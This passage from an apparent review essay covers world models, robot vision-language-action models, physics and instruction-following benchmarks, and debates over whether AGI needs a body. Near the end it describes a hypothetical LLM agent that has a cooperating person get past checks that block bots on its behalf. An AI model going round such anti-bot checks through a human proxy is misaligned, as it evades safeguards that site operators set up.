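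*V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026) included visible patches in the training loss, which raised grasping success by 20 percentage points. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) then built much larger predictors on the new encoder. They were trained on data that included 6,692 hours of recorded actions from 12 kinds of robot, over a hundred times as much as V-JEPA 2-AC had. The task was also harder, because the robot was given only a photograph of the final result. The table shows success rates on a real arm and includes π₀.₅, a vision-language-action model that follows written instructions, for reference.

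| Model | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion parameters | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| π₀.₅ | 5% | 0% | 53% |

The systems received different kinds of goals and training, so this isn't a direct comparison. Zholus and colleagues suspect that π₀.₅ did badly at lifting because verbs like "lift" are rare in its robot data. Specifying the goal with a photograph avoids that problem, but only works when someone can take the photograph.

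RoboJEPA also provides some of the best evidence on how scale affects a world model. A curve fitted to models with up to 2 billion parameters closely predicted the errors of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. In simulation, models began to succeed at pushing an object towards a target only after training had used about 10²² arithmetic operations. But when the arm had to reach around an obstacle, smaller models often beat larger ones until the researchers changed the last stage of training, using sharper images and having models practise predicting ten steps ahead instead of two. The fitted curve is also close to its minimum, so more computation with the same data and training would probably reduce the error only slightly.

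### Testing for surprise

Psychologists study what infants know about objects by showing them possible and impossible events and measuring which they look at longer. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method for machines. Its 1,416 computer-generated videos test whether a model expects objects to continue to exist when hidden, keep their shape, move along continuous paths, and stop when they hit something solid.

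The videos come in sets of four. In one set, a ball rolls down a path that may or may not have a brick in the way, and it either changes course or carries straight on. Carrying straight on is possible only when the path is clear, and changing course is possible only when the brick is there. A model therefore can't succeed just by learning that one kind of motion looks strange.

Bordes and colleagues asked chatbots whether each video was plausible. For models that predict video, they used prediction error as a measure of surprise. This assumes that a model whose predictions follow real physics will make smaller errors on possible videos than on impossible ones, as *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) points out. The table compares accuracy on the older IntPhys test, which has much simpler scenes, with accuracy on the main set of IntPhys 2. Guessing would give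 50%.

| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Cosmos, 4 billion parameters | 85.4% | 49.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| People | – | 96.4% |

V-JEPA had almost solved the simple test but did little better than guessing on the realistic one. This may be partly because IntPhys 2 hides objects for longer. The predictive models typically take in only 16 to 32 frames at a time, so the object may have dropped out of a model's input before the impossible event occurs. On a separate set of videos whose answers are secret, V-JEPA 2 scored 56.4% and Gemini 56.1%, so these results show no advantage for LeCun's approach. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best systems of late 2026 can do.

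### Why realistic video is weak evidence

Video generators now produce scenes that look real, but this doesn't prove that they have learned how the world works. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) tests whether they have, using a benchmark called Physics-IQ. The researchers filmed 66 small experiments, such as a row of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. A model receives the first three seconds of a recording, or only the last frame of that clip, and has to generate the next five seconds. The score depends on whether things move in the right places, at the right times and by the right amount, and on how closely the pixels match the recording. The researchers filmed every experiment twice and set the maximum score of 100 at the similarity between the two recordings, so the benchmark has no human score.

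The best model, VideoPoet, scored 29.5. OpenAI's Sora scored only 10, though its videos looked the most real. When Gemini 1.5 Pro was asked to pick out the generated video from a pair, it correctly identified Sora's 55.6% of the time, close to guessing. Another model's video looks fine frame by frame but shows an impossible sequence, in which someone lowers a burning match into a glass of water and a candle appears from nowhere and catches light.

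A generator can produce convincing video by reproducing what usually happens. In most of its training videos of dominoes, the whole row falls, so a model that has learned only this pattern will look competent until something blocks the row. Viewers also rarely know exactly what should have happened, so a splash with slightly the wrong shape looks as good to them as a correct one. Motamed and colleagues found no significant correlation between realism and physical accuracy across eight models. But with so few models, a correlation would have had to exceed about 0.7 to be significant, so the two may still be related.

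A model can also score low for reasons unrelated to its knowledge of physics. Sora, for example, lost points for cutting to new camera angles. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) audited the benchmark and found unclear instructions for 69 of its 198 test videos and irrelevant movement in 59. Clearer instructions raised the score of Sora's successor, Sora 2, from 12.7 to 25.3, largely because the camera stayed still. But Sora 2 had scored 42.8 with the original instructions in a single run in October 2025, so results may not be stable even for a model with the same name.

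Rädsch and colleagues tested six models on the corrected benchmark with the clearer instructions. The models scored between 25 and 35, and xAI's Grok Imagine scored highest. By June 2026, the best score on the original version was 62.6, still well below what a second real recording would score. Both versions also penalise a video that shows a different but equally possible outcome.

Motamed and colleagues also object that a model cannot separate causes from coincidences using passive data, a familiar argument for embodiment. A model trained only on video may learn that people open umbrellas shortly before the pavement gets wet, but it cannot test whether the umbrellas make the pavement wet. Videos do show people intervening, as when someone knocks over a glass, so they provide some evidence about causes. But LeCun's own systems became useful for robots only after training on recorded actions,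 and the amount of such data grew a hundredfold between V-JEPA 2-AC and RoboJEPA.

### AMI Labs and its rivals

AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), but had shown little in public by the autumn. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026) reports that in September Michael Rabbat, AMI's vice-president for world models, described the company as in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss products. The company has explored uses in manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors. Begeek's *World models* (2026) suggests that world-model companies keep quiet so that competitors cannot copy them. The robot results that support LeCun's approach come from Meta rather than AMI Labs. Tech Times also describes preprints from LeCun's own circle in May as showing that current models "stay brittle".

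Several companies that build language models also train on video, including OpenAI with Sora, xAI with Grok Imagine and Google with Veo. World Labs, a start-up founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, describes in *Atlas* (2026) a single model trained on text, images, video and three-dimensional scenes. Li says world models learn "the statistical structure of space and time", which describes a video generator well. LeCun sets a stricter requirement in ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026), where he defines a world model as something that lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions". A generator that only continues a clip doesn't do this, though Cosmos did after researchers trained it on robot actions.

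These products are consistent with LeCun's claim that text alone isn't enough, since their developers also used more than text. But they weaken his contrast between language models and world models, because the same companies now build both. The language models that wrote down the rules of ARC-AGI-3 games and used them to plan moves also had world models by his definition, though of very simple worlds.

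His preference for encodings over pixels is harder to judge. Rädsch and colleagues attribute the record score on Physics-IQ to a method that uses a latent world model, which predicts encodings, to steer a video generator towards more physically plausible results. If this method continues to work, the two kinds of model may be more useful together than separately. A fair comparison would train both on the same video and robot recordings, allow them the same amount of computation for planning, and test them on the same tasks. The comparison with Cosmos did not meet these conditions.

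## Following new instructions with a robot body

The robot arm that planned with V-JEPA 2 needed a photograph of the desired result, but most people would rather tell a robot what to do in words. Suppose a robot has learned to put cups in the sink and plates on the shelf, and someone asks it to put a cup on the shelf. It has to combine a known action, object and place in a new way, much as Lake and Baroni's networks had to with "jump twice". The networks only had to write JUMP JUMP, but the robot also has to find the cup, grip it and reach a shelf that is higher than the sink. If it fails, we can't tell from the failure alone whether it misunderstood the instruction or fumbled the movement.

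### Moravec and Brooks

In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at draughts or on intelligence tests far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. He attributed this difference, now known as Moravec's paradox, to evolution. Sight and movement have been evolving in animals for hundreds of millions of years, so these skills are very good and we hardly notice using them. Abstract reasoning is recent, and may seem hard only because we are not very good at it.

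In late 2026, AI models complete software tasks that take skilled people more than a day, but robots still often fail to make a bed. Another possible explanation for this gap is a shortage of data. The internet already contained a vast amount of text, but no comparable record of how joints and fingers move. If this shortage is the main cause, the gap should narrow as companies collect more data.

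Rodney Brooks, another roboticist, concluded that researchers should build intelligence through action from the start. He built complete robots and designed each behaviour by hand, starting with avoiding obstacles and adding wandering and exploring once that worked. His robots had no central map or symbolic description of the room because, as *Embodied GPT-5.1* (Spinelli and Martins, 2026) quotes his slogan, "the world is its own best model". A robot that can look again doesn't need to remember where the chair was. But looking doesn't help it put a cup back where it was this morning, and instructions often concern things the robot can't currently see.

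Developers of most current robot models reverse Brooks's order by starting with a model that has learned from text and images without a body, then teaching it to move.

### From camera images to movements

A vision-language-action model begins as a vision-language model trained on web data. Developers then train it on recordings of robots, many of them operated remotely by people. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example from the company Physical Intelligence. The model takes images from up to four cameras, the positions of the robot's joints, and an instruction. A vision-language model with about 4 billion parameters turns these inputs into vectors. A smaller network, called the action expert, uses the vectors to produce the next 50 movements, which last one second on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 movements while the model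 prepares the next set from newer images.

One of the two common ways to produce the movements is to treat them as text. If a joint's command runs from −1 to 1, we can divide that range into 256 steps and give each step a token, so the model outputs movements as it outputs words. This is simple but can be slow. An arm that needs seven numbers per movement and makes 50 movements a second would need 350 tokens a second, unless the developers compress them.

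The other way is to start with random movements and gradually refine them. In flow matching, training mixes a recorded movement a with random noise ε,

x = (1 − t)ε + ta

where t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the recorded movement). The network sees x and learns to predict a − ε, the direction from the noise to the movement. To control a robot, it starts from new noise and takes several small steps in the predicted direction. Suppose the noise for one joint is −2 degrees and the predicted direction is +12 throughout. Each of five equal steps adds 2.4, so the joint ends up at 10 degrees. In practice, the prediction changes a little at each step.

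Like diffusion models, flow matching generates one possible outcome at a time instead of an average. If the arm passes a vase on the left in half of the recordings and on the right in the other half, the trained robot goes around one side instead of hitting the vase. In π0.7, the vision-language model learns to predict movement tokens, while the action expert uses flow matching to refine the movements that the robot makes.

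Web data can teach a model what a soup spoon looks like and what people do with it, but not how far to turn a particular wrist joint to pick one up. Physical Intelligence measured how much each data source contributes by removing parts of the training data for an earlier model, π0.5. The table shows percentages. "Unfamiliar" tests are those that differed from the training data.

| Training data | Familiar: followed instruction | Familiar: succeeded | Unfamiliar: followed instruction |
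|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 86 | 83 | 94 |
| No web data | 86 | 82 | 80 |
| No data from the older collection of various robots | 74 | 67 | 67 |
| No data from fixed robots in many other places | 66 | 57 | 33 |

Web data made almost no difference in familiar tests but helped in unfamiliar ones. Robot data from many other places helped far more, even though it came from stationary robots and the tests used a mobile one. The two kinds of test were probably not equally hard, since the full model followed instructions more often in the unfamiliar ones.

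### gSCAN and RT-2

In 2020, Laura Ruis, Brenden Lake, Marco Baroni and others connected SCAN's commands to a visible scene. In their test, gSCAN, a network sees a grid of coloured shapes and a command such as "walk to the small red circle", and has to output the right moves. The network got about 98% of ordinary test commands right. But it got only about 24% right when the target was a red square, because its training had included other red targets and other squares but never a red square as the target. It also got every command wrong when the target was to the south-west. It had learned to go south and to go west, but had never had to go south-west in training. Every move in gSCAN works perfectly, so clumsy movement can't explain these failures to recombine what the network had learned.

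In 2023, Google DeepMind built RT-2 by training a large vision-language model, already pretrained on web data, to output robot movements as tokens. With unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and surroundings, RT-2 succeeded about 62% of the time, compared with 32% for its predecessor, RT-1. It could also follow instructions that depended on knowledge missing from the robot data, such as moving an object to a particular number or symbol. Web pretraining helped the robot handle new objects and instructions, but its movements were still limited to the kinds in the robot data.

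### New homes, objects and tasks

More recent models can do some tasks for which nobody deliberately collected robot data. Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms it had never seen, using 14 scenarios with three to six instructions each, and it did much better than the company's earlier models. In its training data, robots always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. π0.7 could usually do the opposite when told to, while the earlier models had trouble.

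The robot followed some unusual instructions better when a second model drew an image of what the scene should look like a few seconds later. The robot needed this help to move food from the microwave to the fridge after training only on the reverse task. The image model had learned from the web and could draw the unfamiliar result, which gave the robot a target.

π0.7 also folded shirts with a pair of large industrial arms, though all its folding data came from other, mostly smaller robots. It succeeded 80% of the time. Ten expert operators, who were also folding shirts with these arms for the first time, succeeded 80.6% of the time. On the smaller robots, people often tilt the gripper to press the cloth against the table, but π0.7 gripped it from directly above, which suits the larger arms better. This is good evidence that the model learned something more general than a sequence of joint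 positions.

The robot needed more help with longer tasks. Asking it to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer would not have worked, so a person coached it with instructions such as "open the air fryer". Ai and colleagues then trained another model to give these instructions, and it did about as well as the human coach. The robot carried out a combination of steps that nobody had shown it but that a person had worked out.

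Success rates were often above 90% on tasks in the training data and between 60% and 80% on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. Ai and colleagues say they cannot be sure which tasks are new, because such a large dataset may contain similar actions under other names. For example, they had no robot recordings of the air-fryer task, but similar appliances appeared in videos of people and in data from other sources.

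The company Figure ran a larger test in 30 rented homes in the San Francisco area that were unfamiliar to its humanoid robots. The robots used a model called Helix 2.5 to tidy living rooms, make beds and fold towels. According to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), they completed 237 of 420 trials, or 56%. Under the strict scoring described in 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys to pass the tidying task, and a single safety intervention by a person counted as a failure. A robot that handled each toy correctly 96% of the time and never recovered from a mistake would put away all 14 toys in only about 56% of trials.

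Figure had already trained the robots to do all three chores in other places, so the test shows how well they cope with new rooms and objects but gives little evidence about new instructions. The company also reports that the same network succeeded only 9% of the time without pretraining on recordings of human behaviour. That network started from random parameters, so the comparison shows that the recordings are much better than no pretraining, but not whether they are better than the web data other companies use. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, describes a substantial gap between these results and dependable housework.

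Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 controls a humanoid "from feet to fingertips" (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*), but *Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* (Constantin, 2026) reports that its dexterity still lagged. Version 2.5 followed in November, and its stated aims included better dexterity and reliability. Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) calls it the company's most capable vision-language-action model. Controlling more of the body makes more tasks physically possible, but it doesn't by itself make a robot better at understanding new requests.

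One demonstration comes closer to recombination. 极客公园's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展* (2026) describes how researchers taught a robot running the model GEN-1.5 to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush, then replaced the brush with a banana. The robot laid the banana sideways against the table and swept with it. It had evidently learned something about sweeping that didn't depend on the brush, though a single demonstration can't show how often it would succeed.

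### Robots that ignore the instruction

A model can score highly while hardly using its instructions. LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for robot arms, tests models on the same tasks they trained on, with only tiny changes in where objects start. In 2025, two teams made larger changes. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models after changing one aspect of the scene or instruction at a time. The table shows success rates in per cent for two of the better-known models.

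| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.1 | 94.2 |
| Background | 92.4 | 78.5 |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5 | 61.0 |
| Layout of objects | 77.1 | 70.4 |
| Camera position | 59.7 | 15.8 |
| Arm's starting position | 37.2 | 6.6 |

OpenVLA-OFT seemed to handle reworded instructions fairly well. But when Fei and colleagues removed the instruction entirely, the model succeeded about as often as before on one group of tasks. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the models tended to carry out the original task. Rewording an instruction doesn't change the correct action, so a model that ignores the instruction can still do well.

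In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found the same behavior. When they replaced "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with "fdsgfdsgsd", the arm made nearly the same movements. When they removed the bottle, the arm closed its gripper on the empty space where the bottle usually stood. They also found that a model could put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on, but consistently failed when given one instruction to do both.

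These failures are partly due to the training data. If the salad dressing always appears in the same arrangement with the same instruction, the model can ignore the words and do just as well in training by relying on the picture. The results therefore show what these models learned from a narrow set of demonstrations. They do not show that the models' architecture prevents them from following instructions. After Zhou and colleagues moved the objects, π0.5, which had more varied training than π0, still succeeded 38% of the time on one group of tasks, while π0 and OpenVLA scored zero.

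Newer models are much more robust to altered conditions. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives π0.5 an overall score of 84.6% on LIBERO-Plus, compared with 71.4% for OpenVLA-OFT. In *RoboSeed* (2026), a model that scored 96.75% on the original tasks still succeeded in 80.03% of 10,030 altered versions without extra training. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 96.2% with a changed starting position for the arm, where none of the ten models of 2025 had exceeded about 50%. It also reports 91.2% with changed instructions. But these instructions are rephrasings, and a model can pass that test without reading them, so swapping the target object would better test whether the newer models use the instructions.

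### Which words matter to the robot

A robot could follow some parts of an instruction and neglect others. *Scale Up Strategically* (Qi, Ye and colleagues, 2026) separates instructions into a verb, a colour, an object, a size and a place, as in "grasp the smallest red cube on the left of the table". With five or six choices for each part, there are 6,480 possible instructions.

To compare two of these factors, they train a model on data in which the factors always go together. For example, every star might be blue and every cup red. They then ask for the blue cup in a scene that has only a blue star and a red cup. Reaching for the star means the model followed the colour, and reaching for the cup means it followed the object. If N₁ is the number of trials in which it followed the first factor and N₂ the number in which it followed the second, the score is

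D = (N₁ − N₂) / (N₁ + N₂)

which is 1 if the model always follows the first factor, −1 if it always follows the second, and 0 if it follows them equally often. For colour against object, π0.5 scored 0.573, so it followed the colour in about 79% of the trials in which it followed either.

Qi and colleagues tested six models and found that colour generally had the most influence, followed by object, place, verb and size. The result for size is clear for most models. The evidence that the models neglect verbs is weaker, because when verb competed directly with colour, five of the six were within 7 percentage points of an even balance.

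The impossible request also has no right answer because, as with the coloured toys described earlier, the training data don't establish whether colour or shape matters. Choosing the blue star therefore isn't exactly a mistake, but the test is still useful because it shows what a model assumes when the data fit either reading.

Qi and colleagues used the ranking to decide which demonstrations to collect. Their method adds examples that vary the neglected factor, along with a staircase of combinations. A staircase might start with a green bun on the left, followed by a green bun in the middle, a white bun in the middle and a white bun on the right. Each step shares a colour or a place with the next, so the examples connect all the values, as the coverage condition requires. They compared this method with random combinations and with an L-shaped pattern, which starts from one combination and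 varies one factor at a time. The table shows how many of 48 trials succeeded on a real robot arm.

| Task and what varied | Demonstrations | L-shaped | Random | Qi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buns: colour and place | 100 | 11 | 18 | 26 |
| Buns: colour and place | 200 | 18 | 23 | 31 |
| Pizza: sauce and place | 100 | 17 | 24 | 30 |
| Cups: verb and colour | 100 | 18 | 23 | 32 |

Overall, the new method succeeded in 119 of 192 trials and random choice in 88, a difference unlikely to be due to luck, though each row has too few trials to be conclusive on its own. With buns, 100 demonstrations chosen by the new method beat 200 random ones. The trials covered all 16 instructions in each task, including those in the training data, so they do not measure recombination alone. In simulation, the method usually matched or beat the others, but on one test of verb and size it scored 51%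 against 68% for random choice.

The L-shaped pattern produced poor results here, although the same design lets 28 examples determine 1,000 objects when the learner already represents each factor separately and adds them up. These robot models apparently do not do this, or do not do it well enough to control an arm.

### Giving GPT-5.1 a body

Spinelli and Martins connected GPT-5.1 to a small two-wheeled robot with a camera, a simpler approach than training a robot model. They asked GPT-5.1 to find and touch a toy penguin. After each picture, the model wrote a short explanation and chose one command, either to drive forward or backward for some number of seconds or to turn by some number of degrees. The harness kept all earlier pictures and explanations in the model's input.

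The robot reached the toy penguin in four of five trials, and in the fifth it got stuck against a table leg that it could not feel. In one run, it drove forward until the penguin on its left disappeared from view. The model wrote that the penguin was probably now further to the left, and turned the robot that way. In a harder task, the robot had to knock the penguin over. It hit the penguin, backed away to look, saw that it was still standing and hit it again. The robot succeeded in two of five trials, found the penguin but failed to knock it over in one, and never found it in the other two.

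Spinelli and Martins conclude that physical understanding can emerge in a model without a body, against the view that intelligence must develop through one. The experiment supports a modest version of this claim, since the model predicted how its own movement would change what it saw. But with five trials per task, the results are very uncertain. Four successes out of five are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 30% to 99%. They also did not compare the model with a simple program that turns towards the penguin and drives, and outsiders cannot check whether GPT-5.1's training included material from robots or simulations.

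The model also made some odd mistakes. It often drove forward before facing the penguin, so it approached in a spiral. In one run it lost sight of the toy beside it and set off towards another penguin across the room.

The set-up also avoids most of what Moravec thought was difficult. The floor was flat, and other software controlled the motors. The robot stood still while GPT-5.1 did the spatial reasoning, but an arm folding a shirt could not wait several seconds between movements. The result is more of a problem for Brooks's position, because the model used memory to find an object that was no longer in its camera's view.

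### Does more robot data keep helping?

Figure puts the optimistic case most simply in *Introducing Index*, where it describes generalisation as a data problem. The company says Index, its collection of recordings of people doing physical tasks, grows by 35 minutes every second, or about 50,000 hours a day. It also reports that its robots improved predictably as the pretraining data grew, much as language models do. The rise from 9% to 56% fits that claim, but it only compares results with and without pretraining, so it cannot show whether the improvement is steady.

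The π0.7 experiments show that the effect of more data depends on what the data contain and how developers label them. Ai and colleagues trained laundry-folding models on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of their recordings, and on all of them. Models that received labels for speed, quality and mistakes kept improving as the training data grew to include worse recordings. Without the labels, more data could make the models worse, presumably because they learned to imitate the bad folding as well as the good. In another experiment, removing the most varied fifth of the robot data greatly reduced success on new tasks, while removing a random fifth did far less harm.

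*PerturBot* (2026) examines a shortage of variety more directly. With ordinary demonstrations, each doubling of the data raised π0.5's success rate by an average of 6.0 percentage points. At that rate, going from 60% to 90% would take five doublings, or 32 times as much data. The extra demonstrations made the model more skilful, but a measure of how much it relied on the relevant evidence hardly changed. A training method that alters the demonstrations to break shortcuts that bypass this evidence gained 16.2 points per doubling and also increased the model's reliance on the evidence. With 125 demonstrations, this method did as well as ordinary training with 1,000.

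So more robot data does seem to help, but adding more of the same data is an expensive way to improve a model and may leave its shortcuts in place. The variety of data a robot can collect is also limited. Roy and colleagues point out that a robot encounters only a narrow, changing part of the world at any one time, and that trying things out can cause lasting damage. A robot therefore can't practise some tasks, such as using a kitchen knife, as freely as a language model can practise arithmetic.

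Customers still have to supply some of the missing data. Physical Intelligence opened its latest models to outside developers in October 2026. Its announcement, *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), described a service in which customers upload recordings from their own robots and train the model further for each use. The company says its newest model needs less of this data than before. If general robot data keeps improving how well these models handle new instructions, customers should need to add less and less of their own, and eventually none for ordinary tasks.

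## Whether general intelligence requires either

A completely paralysed person can't fold a towel, but nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. It is less obvious whether a machine that can prove theorems but can't fold a towel has general intelligence. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) was here, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it had arrived. As AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out, neither man defined AGI, and there is no generally accepted test for it.

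### Definitions that include or exclude physical skill

The broadest definitions of AGI require a system to do any task that a person can, so they require physical skill by definition, whatever we think about the nature of intelligence. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, uses a separate term, "Physical AGI", for systems that act effectively across different tasks, environments and bodies, and learn what they lack without being redesigned for each task.

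Other definitions cover only cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores ten abilities, including reasoning, memory, vision and hearing, and gives each the same weight. It leaves out movement and touch because it is meant to measure the mind rather than its sensors and motors. If physical skill were added as an eleventh ability with equal weight, a machine without a body could score at most 91%, short of the 100% required for AGI. GPT-5 scored 57% on the ten abilities. It scored zero for storing new long-term memories, a gap that a body would not obviously fix.

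According to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026), Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, also means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities by "AGI". A framework from the same company, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), is harder to classify. It lists ten faculties and includes control of a body under one of them, "generation", together with writing, speaking and using a computer. The framework doesn't specify how evaluators should combine the scores, so a system that writes very well but can't move could do well or badly on this faculty.

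OpenAI's charter defines AGI economically, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, an AI that outperformed people at all desk work but did no physical work would qualify if desk work produced 60% of economic value, but not if it produced 40%. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, doubt that OpenAI meant to include robotics, because the company closed its robotics division in 2021. They compare nine definitions and conclude that physical skill makes a system more general but isn't a prerequisite for AGI.

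| Definition | Does it require physical skill? |
|---|---|
| Any task that a person can do | Yes |
| Most economically valuable work (OpenAI) | Unclear |
| Ten faculties, one of which includes movement (Burnell and colleagues) | Depends on the scoring |
| Ten cognitive abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | No |
| Most non-physical tasks (Morris and colleagues) | No |

In 2022 Gary Marcus proposed five tests for AGI, including working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, which requires a robot. He also co-wrote the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which doesn't require one. These positions are compatible if cooking is good evidence of general intelligence but not part of its definition.

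### Does intelligence need a body to develop?

Even if general intelligence is defined only by cognitive abilities, a machine might need a body to acquire them. Morris and colleagues allow that some cognitive tasks may depend on knowledge of the world that only a body can provide.

Kremelberg, in *Embodiment as a Necessary A Priori of General Intelligence*, argues from neuroscience that general intelligence requires a body. People understand language about actions using some of the brain areas that control movement, and all brains evolved in bodies that had to survive. Kremelberg suggests that machines may need counterparts of these brain areas even to acquire language. LLMs have since learned to use language fluently without them, so this suggestion looks wrong, at least for the use of language. The fact that all brains evolved in bodies is also weak evidence that intelligence requires a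 body. It doesn't show this on its own, just as the fact that every known mind developed in living cells doesn't show that intelligence requires cells.

Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024), in *A Call for Embodied AI*, object mainly to how LLMs learn. They describe these models as static networks that can't evolve with experience or look for valuable new information. In their view, more data and computation won't fix this. They cite a 1963 experiment in which one kitten controlled a carousel by moving while another rode on it passively. Both saw the same things, but only the active kitten developed normal use of its vision.

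But the passive kitten had a body too. It lacked control over what it saw, so the experiment is evidence that acting matters, not that having a body does. The experiment also concerns how animals learn to use their eyes, so we can learn little from it about abstract reasoning.

Paolo and colleagues might accept much of this, because they count as embodied anything that can perceive, affect and learn from its environment. Their examples include a router that adapts to network traffic, which most people would call situated rather than embodied. They also consider social media recommendation systems closer to embodiment than LLMs, because these systems learn almost entirely from how users respond. Yet recommendation systems are far less general than LLMs, so learning through interaction evidently isn't enough for general intelligence, though it may be necessary.

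### Having intelligence and demonstrating it

Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, argue that a system needs embodiment both to have general intelligence and to convince people that it does. They point out that even abstract planning depends on physical limits, since a planner can't find a feasible route without considering the ceiling's height and how much weight the floor can hold. The planner does need this information, but a body is only one way to get it. An architect can tell from drawings whether a floor will support a piano without ever standing on it.

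They also argue that language gives only an interpretation of reality. Any explanation of why a banana is ripe enough to eat ultimately relies on people having eaten bananas of a similar colour. But a speaker who has never eaten a banana can give the same explanation.

Tan and Jaiswal anticipate the reply that controlling a body is robotics, not intelligence. They answer that the same argument would let us exclude vision and language too, until only abstract reasoning was left. This is a fair challenge to Hendrycks and colleagues, whose line between mind and body is partly a convention, since they exclude touch but include keeping time to music.

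Another possibility is that general intelligence requires the ability to learn to control a body, but not a body itself. Some paralysed people, for example, have learned to control a robot arm through a brain implant. GPT-5.1 showed a very limited form of this ability when Spinelli and Martins connected it to a wheeled robot.

A separate argument concerns how general intelligence could be demonstrated. There is no agreed test, so Tan and Jaiswal expect recognition to depend on what convinces people. They think most discerning researchers would not be fully convinced until an AI had successfully operated a robot in uncontrolled, everyday situations for a long time. Brockman and Huang did not require such a demonstration, but both help run companies that benefit from claims of AGI. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser interviewed two researchers whose doubts were not about the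 lack of a body. Joscha Bach said a truly intelligent system should not need to consume the whole internet, and Ben Goertzel found that Astra lacked a creative spark.

A robot in an ordinary home would still be a good test, because the real world is unpredictable and never repeats itself exactly. Running an online business for a year would test many of the same abilities, though not the physical ones.

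### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, take an intermediate position. They examine five definitions of intelligence and argue that a system with the following four properties would satisfy all of them:

- **Motivation.** The system treats some states as better than others. This needs grounding, because symbols alone don't make one state better than another.
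- **Prediction.** The system predicts what comes next. LLMs show that this does not need grounding.
- **Understanding of causes.** The system learns which of its actions change its environment. This needs an environment with consistent rules, which could be digital.
- **Learning from experience.** The system uses past results to reach better states, so it again needs something outside its symbols to determine which states are better.

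They argue that none of these requires a body, and imagine an LLM agent that has to earn a set amount of money in a fixed time. It writes its own tools, keeps notes in files, sells services such as code fixes, and expands whatever earns the most. A cooperative person transfers money and gets past checks that block bots, but only on the agent's instructions. The agent relies on someone else's body for a few steps, much as a remote worker relies on other people for physical tasks.

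The conclusion about bodies is better supported than the conclusion about grounding. If the four properties are enough for intelligence, and a machine without a body could have all four, then intelligence doesn't require a body. But this doesn't show that intelligence requires each of the four, because other properties might also be enough. Ma and Narayanan add that prediction alone would not satisfy any of the five definitions. This shows that a system needs something besides prediction, but not that this addition must require grounding.

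Their sense of grounding is also easy to satisfy. They count programs that master Go through trial and error as examples of successful learning, and training LLMs on human preferences as an example of grounded feedback. If these are enough for grounding, the requirement excludes little more than systems that only predict.

Others reject both requirements, at least for some kinds of intelligence. Chalmers imagines a machine that proves theorems about numbers without ever having had senses, though its intelligence might not be general. Morris and colleagues define AGI by what a system can do rather than how it does it. Under their definition, a system that performed well enough across the required tasks would qualify even if its words had no grounding.

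Ma and Narayanan deny that intelligence requires physical intuition, but they concede that a body may be the only practical way to acquire it. This concession matters because two definitions of general intelligence require a machine to understand how objects behave, whether or not it has a body. Hendrycks and colleagues' questions about common sense include what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete, and Burnell and colleagues would test knowledge of intuitive physics. The practical question is whether a machine can learn enough about this from text, video and simulations. LeCun doubts that text is enough but, as Tan and Jaiswal observe, his work on world models hardly mentions a need for a body.

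### What the mathematical proofs show

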